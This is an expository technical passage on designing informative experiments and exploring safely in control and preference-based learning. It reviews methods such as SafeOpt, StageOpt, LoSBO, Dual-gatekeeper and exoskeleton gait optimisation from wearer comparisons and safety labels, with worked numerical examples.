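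Switching off is safe only while the system stays the same. Industrial equipment wears out and its raw materials vary, so operators have to repeat the identification, preferably without stopping production. *Autonomous Maintenance of Advanced Process Control* (Guidi, Larsson and colleagues, 2014) describes one such case, a distillation column at a South African refinery that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The column works best with a pressure difference close to 40 kilopascals but floods if it goes higher, so there is little room for probing. Larsson, Rojas and colleagues ran the method on this column during normal operation and reported the results in *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control with excitation (MPC-X)* (2015). The updated models improved performance in all the experiments, although some implementation problems arose.

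An operator may find it easier to say how much disturbance is tolerable than how precise a model must be. In *Closed-Form Input Design for Identification under Output Feedback with Perturbation Constraints*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) maximise the information gained within a fixed limit on the disturbance. They leave the existing controller in place and add a small extra input at each step. Information grows with the square of the total input, so the best extra input is always at one end of its permitted range. The algorithm therefore only has to compare the two ends.

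In 100 simulated runs, a standard random signal that switches between two values often disturbed the output by more than 25% of its target. The method of Hu and colleagues kept the average disturbance within limits as low as 8%, and the resulting models were only slightly less accurate. It also tracks the estimated error in a chosen property of the system, so the operator can see when to stop. The error in the long-run effect of the input fell to a few per cent after about five seconds.

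### The best experiment depends on the answer

All these designs are partly circular. The matrix $H$ and the information that a given input will produce both depend on the true parameters, which the experiment is meant to estimate.

The simplest remedy is to design the trial from a rough first estimate. In the real water-tank test, Annergren and colleagues took their first estimates from the equipment's specification, which put one parameter at 1.6; a long experiment later gave 2.32. The resulting design used more than twice the input power that a design based on the accurate values would have needed, but it still identified the right pump to vary. In one of their simulations, where the first estimates were within about 3% of the truth, all 100 designed experiments produced acceptable models, compared with 78 of 100 using random noise of equal power.

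The engineer can also update the design as data arrive. Huang, Hjalmarsson and Gerencsér (2013), in *Adaptive input design for LTI systems*, study an algorithm that keeps redesigning the input as if its latest estimate of the system were correct. They give conditions under which, for stable linear systems with one input and one output, its estimates eventually become as accurate as those from an experiment designed with full knowledge of the system. The early inputs are suboptimal, but their effect on accuracy becomes negligible as data accumulate. This result is less reassuring for an exoskeleton session of 20 comparisons, because the early trials make up much of the data.

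A *robust* design instead supplies enough information for every parameter value that is still plausible. It needs no updating, but it may probe the system harder than its true parameter values require.

*Targeted exploration* combines a robust guarantee with probing aimed at the final task. In *Sequential learning and control*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023) use a probing input made of sine waves and choose the strength of each wave. Before the experiment starts, they use these strengths and the initial uncertainty to calculate the minimum information it will provide, which limits how uncertain the parameters can be afterwards.

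Venkatasubramanian and colleagues design the experiment's sine-wave inputs together with a rule for turning the resulting estimate into a controller, since the estimate is not available in advance. Their design uses as little input energy as possible while guaranteeing the final controller's performance with high probability. Their statistical bounds assume a very long experiment, so the guarantee is only approximate for a short one.

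Hjalmarsson's 2018 lecture, *Active Application Oriented Learning of Complex Dynamical Systems with Application to MPC*, gives a rule of thumb that requires less knowledge of the system. For one common type of controller, the experiment that loses the least performance is a scaled version of the conditions in which the system will run. Someone who knows how a device should operate therefore has a good idea of how to test it.

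### The price of information from comparisons

The same calculation works for a wearer's comparisons. If the exoskeleton has one setting $x$, utility $-(x-t)^2$ and a judge of sharpness $b=1$, the comparisons must supply roughly 77 units of information about the best setting $t$ to give 95% confidence that the final setting loses at most 0.05 in utility.

A balanced pair of settings a distance $d$ apart supplies $d^2$ units of information and lowers the wearer's utility by a total of $d^2/2$ over the two walks. The loss per unit of information is therefore 0.5, whatever the gap, so a wider gap saves time without adding to the total loss. A gap of 1 requires 77 comparisons and a gap of 2 only 19 or 20, but the total loss is about 38 in both cases.

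As before, a wide gap helps only when the midpoint is near the optimum. When the midpoint is off by 1, an agent loses about 6 units of performance per unit of information with a gap of 1, and about 14 with a gap of 2. The agent should begin with moderate gaps, move the midpoint as answers arrive, and widen the gap only when it is fairly sure the midpoint is near the optimum.

### Choosing which pairs to label

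Learned behaviour is harder to plan, because the effects of a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) may be unknown until the agent runs it. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) let the agent execute many pairs of trajectories, then choose which pairs the judge should compare. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

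In each round, the agent runs its current best policy and a policy that would be best for a randomly drawn set of weights. The draw varies most in the directions where the agent's estimate of the weights is least certain. The agent stores the pairs without requesting labels and updates a matrix of the information they would provide if the judge labelled them all. The batch is complete when the determinant of this matrix has grown by a chosen factor, such as two.

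The agent then picks pairs for the judge one at a time, always taking the one that raises the determinant most, a method called *D-optimal design*. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so this method favours directions about which little is known. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, adding 1 to the first raises the determinant from 100 to 101, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 200. The agent stops when the determinant for the chosen pairs matches that of the whole batch, or when it has chosen about as many labels as there are pairs. The judge can answer a batch's questions in any order, or several judges can share them.

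For $d$ unknown weights and $T$ rounds, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa\,d^3\,T\,\log^3(dT/\delta)},$$

where $1+C$ is the factor by which the determinant must grow. The regret again grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and it counts both policies in every pair. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the judge is interrupted rarely in a long run.

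The constant $\kappa$ reflects how little we learn from a lopsided comparison, and is about 150 if utilities can differ by 5. The matrix used to choose pairs leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, so the method may choose a pair with very different features even if the judge's answer is almost certain.

The proof does not guarantee fewer questions, because in the worst case any method with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs a number of labels proportional to $T$. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. A program answered the questions according to the known reward, and they did not test the method with human judges. Over ten runs, the version with optimal design performed best and needed far fewer labels than the version that asked in every round.

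For physical trials, the more important limitation is that the agent chooses what to ask only after every pair has been executed. Suppose a wearer needs a minute to walk in each pair of gaits and five seconds to name the better one. Asking about only 30 of 100 pairs would save the wearer less than six minutes out of 108, and would not reduce the discomfort. By the end of a batch, the wearer may also have forgotten how the first gaits felt, and a video would not restore that feeling.

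To save executions, the agent has to choose informative pairs before running them. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this because searching all possible policies for the most informative pair is computationally intractable. The search is easier for an exoskeleton with six settings. The settings describe each gait, so the agent can calculate how informative many candidate pairs are likely to be and ask the wearer to walk in only the most informative pair.

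### Performance during the experiment and afterwards

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues offer a second algorithm designed only to find a good final policy. It does so, but the behaviour it tries can be poor throughout learning. They leave open whether one algorithm could have both guarantees.

Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, analyse this conflict in a simpler setting. An experimenter gives one of $k$ treatments to each person in a population of $n$, observes a noisy numerical result, and can stop at any time and give everyone else the treatment that looks best. The objective is to minimise

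$$c\times\text{expected length of the experiment}+\text{total regret},$$

where the regret includes people treated after the experiment. A large $c$ favours a quick decision and a small $c$ favours good treatment during the experiment.

In the best strategy for a very large population, the experimenter divides the trials of inferior treatments so that the evidence against each one grows equally fast. The experimenter therefore tests close competitors often and clearly bad treatments rarely. For a given share $\beta$ of trials on the best treatment, this division does not depend on $c$, and only $\beta$ has to change with the objective.

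With two treatments and Gaussian noise, the theory gives a simple trade-off. The length of the experiment is proportional to $1/(\beta(1-\beta))$ and the regret to $1/\beta$:

| Share of trials on the better treatment | Length, relative to the shortest possible | Regret, relative to the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.11 |
| 99% | 25 | 1.01 |

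Raising the share assigned to the best treatment from 50% to 70% removes more than half of the excess regret and makes the experiment only a fifth longer. Going from 90% to 99% removes little regret and makes the experiment about nine times as long. Qin and Russo prove that, for any number of treatments, a 50% share keeps both length and regret within twice their minimums.

How the experimenter divides the other trials also affects how much reward is lost. In a simulation with six treatments and a population of 100 million, a method that concentrated on close competitors stopped after about 4,700 trials on average, while one that divided its exploration equally needed about 13,000. These counts imply a loss during the experiment of about 570 units of reward with the first method and 2,600 with the second.

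When a wearer compares only two gaits, the agent cannot change the share of trials each one gets, because every comparison uses each gait once. It can only decide when to stop. With more gaits, it can choose close competitors to compare and drop the clearly bad ones early.

The theory also assumes that the benefit of a better final choice far outweighs what is lost during the experiment. For one wearer, the "population" is the number of walks still to come. Qin and Russo note that if that number is small, or the gaits are nearly equal, stopping early with an imperfect choice may be better than running a thorough experiment.

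### Dividing information by cost

An agent can compare actions with different costs by dividing each action's expected benefit by its cost. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) applies this rule to design problems with several conflicting objectives, where the judge's utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights. Measuring a new design costs 5 units. Asking the judge to compare two measured designs costs 1, and asking how much one objective would have to change to make them equally good costs 1.15. The agent prefers the second question only if it expects the answer to give at least 15% more information than a comparison.

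Burnat tested the rule with simulated judges and a budget of 500 units. On the hardest problem, the final loss in utility averaged 2.82, compared with 3.77 for a method that asked no questions. With only five runs and standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.91, the difference could be due to chance. The agent spent about 92% of its budget on measuring designs. Executions usually take up most of the budget in physical trials too.

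Burnat measures the benefit of a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about all the weights. This measure can reward knowledge that the agent will not need, as the information bonus in dual control can. The rule compares this reduction in uncertainty with the benefit of measuring a design, which is an expected gain in utility, so the two quantities are in different units. For trials on a person, the agent could instead count only the information that helps to find the best behaviour, as least costly design does.

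Balanced pairs of exoskeleton settings give the same information per unit of lost utility at every gap, so an agent that counted only lost utility would have no reason to avoid hundreds of comparisons between nearly identical gaits. If the time and tiredness of each comparison count as a further loss of 0.5, the information per unit of total loss is 0.4 for a gap of 0.5, 1.0 for a gap of 1 and 1.6 for a gap of 2, so the agent prefers fewer and clearer comparisons.

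## Keeping trials inside known safe limits

An agent that only weighs losses against gains can justify almost any trial if the information is valuable enough. In the earlier choice between a familiar gait and a new one, a single trial raised the total expected utility of the next hundred walks by about 56. If the designer counts a fall as a loss of 50, the agent should run that trial even when a fall is certain. Making the agent cautious does not solve this, because a large enough gain can still outweigh the added penalty on uncertain actions.

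The agent must exclude any trial that would break a hard limit, such as a cap on hip torque, before it compares costs. But it doesn't know beforehand which behaviours respect the limit, and it can't simply try them to find out. It therefore needs a *safe set*, the behaviours it currently believes, with a stated confidence, to satisfy the limits. It also needs a way to enlarge this set while trying only behaviours already in it.

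### Growing the safe set from a seed

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* does this with a Gaussian process. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and three colleagues introduced in 2015. Suppose each trial of an exoskeleton setting $x$ returns a noisy measurement of a safety function $g(x)$, and a setting is safe if $g(x) \ge h$. For example, $g$ could be the highest torque the hip can bear minus the highest torque in the trial, in newton metres, with $h = 0$.

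SafeOpt needs a *seed*, at least one setting that people already know to be safe. After each trial, the Gaussian process gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ of the safety function and a standard deviation $s(x)$. The algorithm combines them into a lower bound,

$$\ell(x) = \mu(x) - k\,s(x),$$

where a larger $k$ gives more confidence. It also needs a number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how much $g$ can change per unit of distance between settings. A new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

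$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. Even if safety fell as fast as $L$ allows all the way from $x$ to $x'$, the new setting would still respect the limit.

The algorithm picks each trial from inside the safe set. The candidates are settings that might be the best and settings near the edge where a good result might enlarge the set. The algorithm tries the candidate with the most uncertain outcome.

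Suppose the true torque gap is 7 at a push strength of 2 and shrinks by 2 for each extra unit of strength, so strengths up to 5.5 are safe. The agent knows only that a strength of 2 is safe and that the gap shrinks by at most 4 per unit. If one trial at any strength gives a lower bound 1 below the true gap there, the first trial, at 2, gives a bound of 6, which permits strengths up to 3.5. A trial at 3.5 raises the limit to 4.25, the next raises it to about 4.63, and later trials bring it closer to 5. Repeating trials at the same strength makes the bound more accurate, so the agent can get closer to 5.5.

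### Separating safety from performance

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that splits this process into two stages. The first stage enlarges the safe set and ignores utility. It repeatedly tries the setting whose safety is most uncertain among those that might enlarge the set, until the upper and lower bounds on safety for all of them are closer together than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. The second stage searches the safe set for the best setting, each time trying the one whose utility could plausibly be highest.

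SafeOpt, by contrast, has to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about utility whenever it picks a trial. That comparison means little if safety depends on a temperature and utility on a gripping force. The separate stages also let a clinician ask only about comfort at first and measure the treatment's benefit later.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial respects all the limits while the safe set is growing. After a finite number of trials, the set includes everything the agent could reach from the seed with measurements accurate to within $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples the theorem's bound on that number. In a second theorem, they show that the search for the best setting finds one whose utility is within a chosen distance of the highest in that set.

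For the proof to hold, the agent has to use

$$k_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $R$ measures the noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ trials could provide. $B$ is an upper limit on the safety function's *norm*, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

StageOpt also has a version in which the judge compares each trial with the one before, so each new comparison takes one new trial instead of two. But the safety function still needs numerical measurements, because a wearer may prefer one gait to another even when both strain the hip too much. Unless the judge can also report danger directly, a sensor has to supply these measurements. The proof about finding the best setting covers only numerical measurements of utility, so the comparison version has no such guarantee.

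Sui and colleagues simulated scenarios with one safety limit, three limits, or one limit with comparisons instead of utility measurements. In each scenario, the algorithms chose among 625 settings on a square grid. Each scenario used 30 random combinations of utility and safety functions, with ten seeds per combination and 100 trials per run. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. An older method that does not build up a safe set failed to find the best setting when it was made cautious enough to match their level of safety.

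The team then used the comparison version to treat a patient with tetraplegia, in 564 trials over ten weeks. Electrodes with 32 channels stimulated the spinal cord while the patient tried to grip. The algorithm chose the pattern of electrodes, and the team tested every frequency and strength within a narrow range. The algorithm tried no unsafe patterns. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region. After about 400, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

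With one patient and no control, we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the algorithm. StageOpt assumes that the patient's response to stimulation does not change, but ten weeks of gripping practice may have strengthened the grip. The safety record is encouraging but also limited. Even if all 564 trials were independent tests, finding no unsafe trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 unsafe trial in 190.

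### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers only the region the agent can reach from the seed. Suppose a push early or late in the stride is safe, but a push in between trips the wearer. An agent that starts with early pushes will never try a late one, even if late pushes are much better. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that the safe set cannot grow beyond what perfect knowledge of the safety function would allow from the same seed. The only remedy is a second seed from someone who already knows that late pushes are safe.

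The guarantee can also fail if $L$ is set too low. In the torque example, an agent that assumes the gap shrinks by at most 1 per unit will accept strengths up to 8 after its first trial, although anything above 5.5 is unsafe. Setting $L$ too high is safe, but makes the set grow more slowly or not at all.

Choosing $k$ causes the most trouble in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb, such as a constant $k$ of 2, 3 or 4, instead of a theoretically valid value. If the safety function has a norm of 10, the formula gives a $k$ of more than 10.

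To test the effect, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with $k = 2$. In 2,862 of the runs, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting. When they calculated $k$ properly and used the correct norm of 10, none of the runs did. But when they entered a norm of 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs were unsafe. They also repeated the comparison on 100 functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials for each:

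| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $k = 2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

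Final performance is the utility of the setting the algorithm rates best, on a scale from 0% at the safety limit to 100% at the true maximum.

An engineer who doesn't know the norm might choose a high value to be safe. But with a value only twice the true one, the algorithm failed to start in more than two thirds of the runs. It is also unclear what counts as a high value, because the norm does not correspond to anything engineers usually know about a system. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as they rely on the norm.

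### Repairs since 2024

LoSBO, in the last row of the table, is the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety check. If a trial at $x$ gives the reading $y$, and the noise is never larger than $E$, a new setting $x'$ is safe when

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

In the torque example, a reading of 7 with $E = 1$ and $L = 4$ again permits strengths up to 3.5. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is safe, whereas SafeOpt guarantees this only with high probability. The Gaussian process still guides the search, so an engineer can tune $k$ without affecting safety.

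The zero violations in the table follow directly from this rule, because Fiedler and colleagues gave LoSBO a correct value of $L$ in their tests. LoSBO's final performance was also the best, which is more informative. But they have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it could reach, and they suspect that it does not in some unusual cases.

Noise can still make a safe trial look unsafe. If the true gap is 0.5 and the noise is $-1$, the reading is $-0.5$, which might trigger an emergency stop. Setting $E$ to twice the largest possible noise prevents such false alarms but makes the safe set grow more slowly.

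Both SafeOpt and LoSBO check every point on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three settings. The six settings of the hip exoskeleton, with ten values each, would give a million points. Fiedler and colleagues therefore offer another version that searches the safe set without a grid.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that LoSBO replaces one unknown with two others, and that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as the norm. An engineer can't simply estimate $L$ from trials, because those trials would already need to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues reply that $L$ has a clear physical meaning and can come from knowledge of the system or a detailed simulation. That is plausible for a motor's torque, but it is harder to see where an engineer would get a limit on how quickly pain increases with the strength of a push.

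Other repairs keep the norm but estimate it from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* goes further and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) construct new confidence bounds and use them to prove safety, but both still need a seed.

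A different approach limits how often trials may be unsafe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a rule that adjusts $k$ after every trial. It keeps a running score $\Delta$ and updates it by

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the permitted rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. A higher score makes the algorithm more conservative. With a permitted rate of 5%, one unsafe trial raises the score as much as 19 safe ones lower it. A wearer might accept such a rule for uncomfortable jolts, but not for falls.

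Practice has changed little so far. Stenger and colleagues report that most applications still set $k$ to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but can still produce usefully careful behaviour. They also mention a study that reported safety violations caused by unsuitable settings in its Gaussian process. LoSBO's approach has, however, reached one practical field, the tuning of steering controllers for cars.

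### Trials with no safe way out

Safe Bayesian optimisation assigns one safety value to a whole trial. In a moving system, a trial can become dangerous before it breaks any limit. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall. If the road allows braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car can stop within 25 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4, it needs 50 metres, so braking can no longer prevent a crash. Whether the car can still avoid the wall depends on the friction, which the driver may have been going fast to find out.

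*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) permits an exploratory manoeuvre only if it leaves the vehicle with a verified backup. The method, Dual-gatekeeper, replans at short intervals. It first plans the normal route using the current estimate of the unknown parameters. Then, for each of several possible durations, it designs a manoeuvre that would reveal more about those parameters and adds a *backup*, a plan the vehicle can follow afterwards without exploring. The manoeuvre and its backup must together pass a safety check, and the plan of not exploring must pass one too.

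The designer also sets a budget for exploration. The method predicts how much more each manoeuvre would cost than not exploring, adds this to the predicted cost of earlier exploration, and rejects the manoeuvre if the total exceeds the budget. It then picks the remaining manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty most, with a preference for short ones. If none remain, the vehicle follows a backup. If no new backup passes the check, the vehicle continues with the last approved plan, which already includes a backup.

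In the strictest version, a plan must be safe for every possible disturbance and every parameter value still consistent with the data. Naveed and colleagues prove that the vehicle then never leaves the safe region and that its predicted exploration cost stays within the budget. The actual cost may exceed the prediction. The proof assumes that disturbances have a known limit, the vehicle's state is measured exactly, and the unknown parameters are constant and lie in a known range. It also assumes that a feasible backup exists whenever the method makes a new plan.

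They tested this version on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose air resistance was unknown. It had to fly to a goal through three different sets of obstacles. The arrival times, in seconds, were:

| Method | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 |
| Learning only from normal flight | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 |
| Adding a bonus for information | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 |
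| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 |

Learning only from normal flight gave most of the improvement. Dual-gatekeeper cut the time by about another 8% on the first course and only about 1% on the other two, using at most about 6% of its budget. The controller with the bonus learned slightly more about the air resistance but flew more slowly on every course, so it again lost time gathering information it did not need.

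### Accepting a small chance of failure

A second test used a simulated racing car with unknown tyre friction. The car's backup was to follow the normal racing line briefly and then return to a slow route along the middle of the track. Naveed and colleagues could not guarantee in advance that this would be safe, so they checked each plan in 1,000 simulated runs with random friction and disturbances. A plan passed if a statistical upper limit on its failure rate was below a chosen tolerance.

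With a tolerance of 5%, the car completed a lap in 76.4 seconds, compared with 77.1 seconds when it learned only from normal driving and 244.9 seconds when it did not learn. Dual-gatekeeper spent 10.5 seconds of the lap on informative manoeuvres, whereas the best controller with an information bonus spent 71 seconds on them and was 1.5 seconds slower.

Naveed and colleagues then varied the tolerance on a slippery road. At 1%, the chosen plan failed in none of the 1,000 simulated runs, and the car broke no limit in the eight seconds that followed. At 5%, the chosen plan failed in 22 runs, and at 10% it failed in 66. Both of these plans made the car exceed the force its tyres could bear.

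One reason may be that the check averages over the friction values that are still possible. In this test they ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, and the true value was 0.45, the slipperiest. A plan that fails only on the slipperiest few per cent of that range passes a 5% check, but it could fail every time on this road. Similarly, an exoskeleton trial with a small average risk across all plausible bodies could carry a large risk for a particular wearer.

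The number of simulations also limits how low a failure rate a check can establish. Because the method tests up to 64 plans at a time, it needs strong evidence for each. A plan with no failures in 1,000 runs still has an upper limit of 0.71% on its failure rate, and showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 7,200 runs without a failure. The guarantee also applies to each planning step separately. A car that carried out 100 independent manoeuvres, each with a 1% chance of failure, would have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

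These experiments have no judge, and the cost of each manoeuvre is known. The safety check would still work for trials of gaits, since it doesn't depend on what a manoeuvre is meant to reveal. An agent could propose an unfamiliar gait and run it only if the wearer could return safely to a familiar one, even mid-stride. The budget would be harder to transfer, because an agent still learning what the wearer likes can't reliably predict the cost of an unfamiliar gait.

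### When safety limits prevent learning

A strict limit can exclude the trials that would show it is too strict. Suppose an exoskeleton changes the strength of its push in steps of 0.5, and the only strength known to be safe has a true torque gap of 1.5. The gap actually shrinks by 2 per unit of strength, so the next step would leave a gap of 0.5 and be safe. But the agent has to allow for the gap shrinking by 4 per unit, so it can take the step only if its lower bound on the current gap is at least 2. Repeating the safe setting will not raise the bound that high, because the true gap is only 1.5. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon, in which a cautious controller acts too weakly to learn, except that here the agent is not allowed to take the informative action.

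Robots that work near people face a similar problem. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) describes a safety monitor that corrects a robot's movements to prevent collisions. The less accurately the robot can predict the person's movements, the larger the safety margin it has to keep. A large margin restricts where the robot can go, so it may learn little about how the person reacts to its approach.

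Pandya and Liu simulated robots that sought out uncertain situations, avoided them or ignored the uncertainty, all under the same monitor. They found that some kinds of exploration improved the robot's model of the person and increased the number of states it could safely enter. Exploring within the limits can therefore loosen them, if they leave some room to explore at the start. The monitor is designed for 99.7% confidence, but it achieves this only if the robot estimates its own uncertainty correctly, which is hardest while its model is still poor.

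The exoskeleton in the example has no such room, so the missing information must come from outside its own trials. An engineer might calculate from the motor's design that the gap shrinks by at most 2.5 per unit. The agent would then need a lower bound of only 1.25 to take the next step. It could reach that bound by repeating the safe setting until its estimate was accurate to within 0.25.

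## Letting the judge report danger

Safe Bayesian optimisation needs a sensor that measures how close each trial came to a limit. No such sensor exists for much of what makes a gait unacceptable. A wearer may feel they are about to fall even when every joint torque is well within bounds. The wearer can report this, but only after the trial has begun, so the report mainly helps the agent avoid similar trials later.

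### Asking wearers about gaits

A group at the California Institute of Technology developed this kind of feedback in a series of studies with Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs with 12 motors. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, three non-disabled people each walked 20 trials with different step lengths. Wearers had difficulty remembering more than two trials, so they compared each gait only with the one before. They could also ask for longer or shorter steps. Afterwards they tried three gaits that the algorithm rated high, middling and low. They did not know the ratings, and all three people ranked the gaits in the same order as the algorithm.

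*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six parameters. With ten values for each, there are a million possible gaits, too many for the algorithm to re-estimate after every answer. The paper's algorithm, LineCoSpar, therefore considers only the gaits already tried and those on a random line through the best gait so far. Six people who had never used an exoskeleton each walked 30 trials, then compared the algorithm's best gait with four random ones. Four of them preferred the algorithm's gait every time, one three times and one only once.

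Both studies looked for the best gait. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map a wearer's preferences across the whole range of gaits, which meant trying more bad ones. They asked three people to label each of 40 gaits "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". A gait was "very bad" if it felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it. The algorithm avoided gaits it predicted would be "very bad". In the last ten trials, most of its predictions were within one category of the wearer's label.

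Comparisons alone could not have identified the gaits to avoid, because they only rank gaits against each other and don't determine the absolute level of utility. A label supplies that level by marking a single gait as above or below a fixed standard.

### Comparisons for performance, labels for safety

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) adds safety labels to LineCoSpar. In each round of the resulting method, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, a robot executes several behaviours. The judge compares their performance and labels each one "safe" or "unsafe".

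The method uses a single utility function $u$ for both kinds of answer and treats a behaviour as unsafe if its utility is below a threshold $h$. Because judges make mistakes, the labels are noisy in the same way as comparisons:

$$P(\text{judge labels } x \text{ unsafe}) = \sigma\left(\frac{h-u(x)}{c}\right),$$

where a larger $c$ means a less reliable judge. With $h=0$ and $c=1$, a behaviour of utility $-2$ gets the label "unsafe" 88% of the time and a behaviour of utility 2 gets it 12% of the time. To update its belief, the agent multiplies the prior by the probability of every comparison and every label.

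The agent then considers only behaviours that satisfy

$$\mu(x)+\lambda\,s(x) > h,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the estimated utility and $s(x)$ its standard deviation. Among these, it draws a random utility function from its belief and runs the behaviour that is best under that function. It repeats the draw for each behaviour in the round.

A negative $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. Cosner and colleagues used $-0.5$. If the belief is Gaussian, this allows behaviours with up to a 31% chance of being unsafe, compared with about 2% for SafeOpt's lower bound with $k=2$. They chose the looser rule because they regard an unsafe trial as undesirable rather than catastrophic. In simulations, lower values of $\lambda$ led to fewer unsafe trials and only slightly slower learning.

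The method was tested on a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. A safety filter changed the robot's speed and direction only as much as needed to keep it clear of them. Four parameters determined how cautious the filter was. With values based on worst-case errors, the robot stayed safe but never reached its goal.

The user first judged 30 rounds in simulation, where the robot's estimates of the obstacles' positions were off by 10 centimetres. Learning then continued on the real robot, with seven rounds indoors and three outdoors on grass. Every round, simulated or real, had three runs. The user ended the indoor and outdoor stages when satisfied with the robot's behaviour. The parameters learned in simulation took the robot between the obstacles with only minor safety violations, and the real robot also got through, indoors and outdoors.

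Of the 120 runs, 90 were simulated, so they could go wrong without damaging anything. In the 30 real runs, the robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and every permitted setting left the filter with some protection against errors. But by relaxing the worst-case values, Cosner and colleagues gave up the full guarantee that came with them. The user's approval covers only the obstacle layouts in the trials, so the robot might still hit something in an untested layout.

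### Recording a crash as a lost comparison

A model can also treat the judge's reports of danger separately from preferences. C-GLISp, an algorithm that Zhu, Piga and Bemporad published in 2022, lets the judge say whether a trial was satisfactory, and learns one function for these answers and another for preferences. It can therefore represent a behaviour that performs well but is unacceptable. The disadvantage is that it must learn both functions from the same few trials.

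*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) avoids the second function. Its method, CrashPBO, lets the judge report a *crash*, defined as any unwanted behaviour that the system can recover from, perhaps after a reset. A crash can be physical, or it can be a successful run that the judge strongly dislikes. The algorithm records a crashed trial as worse than every trial without a crash by adding *virtual comparisons*, which the judge never made.

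If ten trials have succeeded and the eleventh crashes, the algorithm adds ten virtual comparisons, and the crashed setting loses all of them. If the twelfth trial succeeds, the algorithm adds one more, in which the new setting beats the crashed one. After 16 successes and four crashes, there are 64 virtual comparisons, in addition to the judge's comparisons between successful trials. The algorithm never compares two crashes. At least one of the first two trials has to succeed.

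The Gaussian process treats similar settings as having similar utilities, so every lost comparison also lowers the estimates for settings near the crash. The algorithm then becomes less likely to try them. It chooses new trials by an existing rule called EUBO, which looks for the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. If one member of the pair is always the best setting so far, $x_{\text{best}}$, the rule picks the new setting $x$ that maximises

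$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(x),\,u(x_{\text{best}})\}\big].$$

Crash reports change only the data, so they work with any other rule for choosing trials and add no parameters to tune.

However, the virtual comparisons can make the algorithm far too certain. Suppose a setting is initially equally likely to be 2 units better or 2 units worse than ten successful settings of equal utility. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one lost comparison lowers the probability that it is better from 50% to 12%. Ten lower it to about two in a billion, even though the judge has seen only one crash.

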